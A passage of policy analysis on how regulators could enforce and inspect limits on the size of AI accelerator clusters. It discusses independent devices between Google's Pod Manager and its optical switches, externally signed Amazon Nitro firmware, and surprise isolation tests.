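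A regulator could reduce these conflicts by keeping one part of the approval process outside the company. At Google, it could place a small, independently controlled device between Pod Manager and the optical switches. The device would pass on a mirror setting only if the requested cluster was no larger than the authorised size. At Amazon, an outside body could sign any Nitro firmware that changed the limit. Both companies would need an emergency procedure for repairs, and inspectors would have to check for other connections between the chips.

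Inspectors could also test whether accelerators are kept apart instead of requiring every system to do it the same way. They might choose two groups of accelerators that shouldn't be able to communicate, ask the operator to send a large file between them and measure what arrives. Google could pass by disconnecting the light path, Amazon by blocking the traffic at a Nitro card, and an Ultra Ethernet cluster by rejecting messages without the right key. The operator could remove the control after the visit, so inspectors would need independent monitoring between tests or the ability to repeat them without warning.
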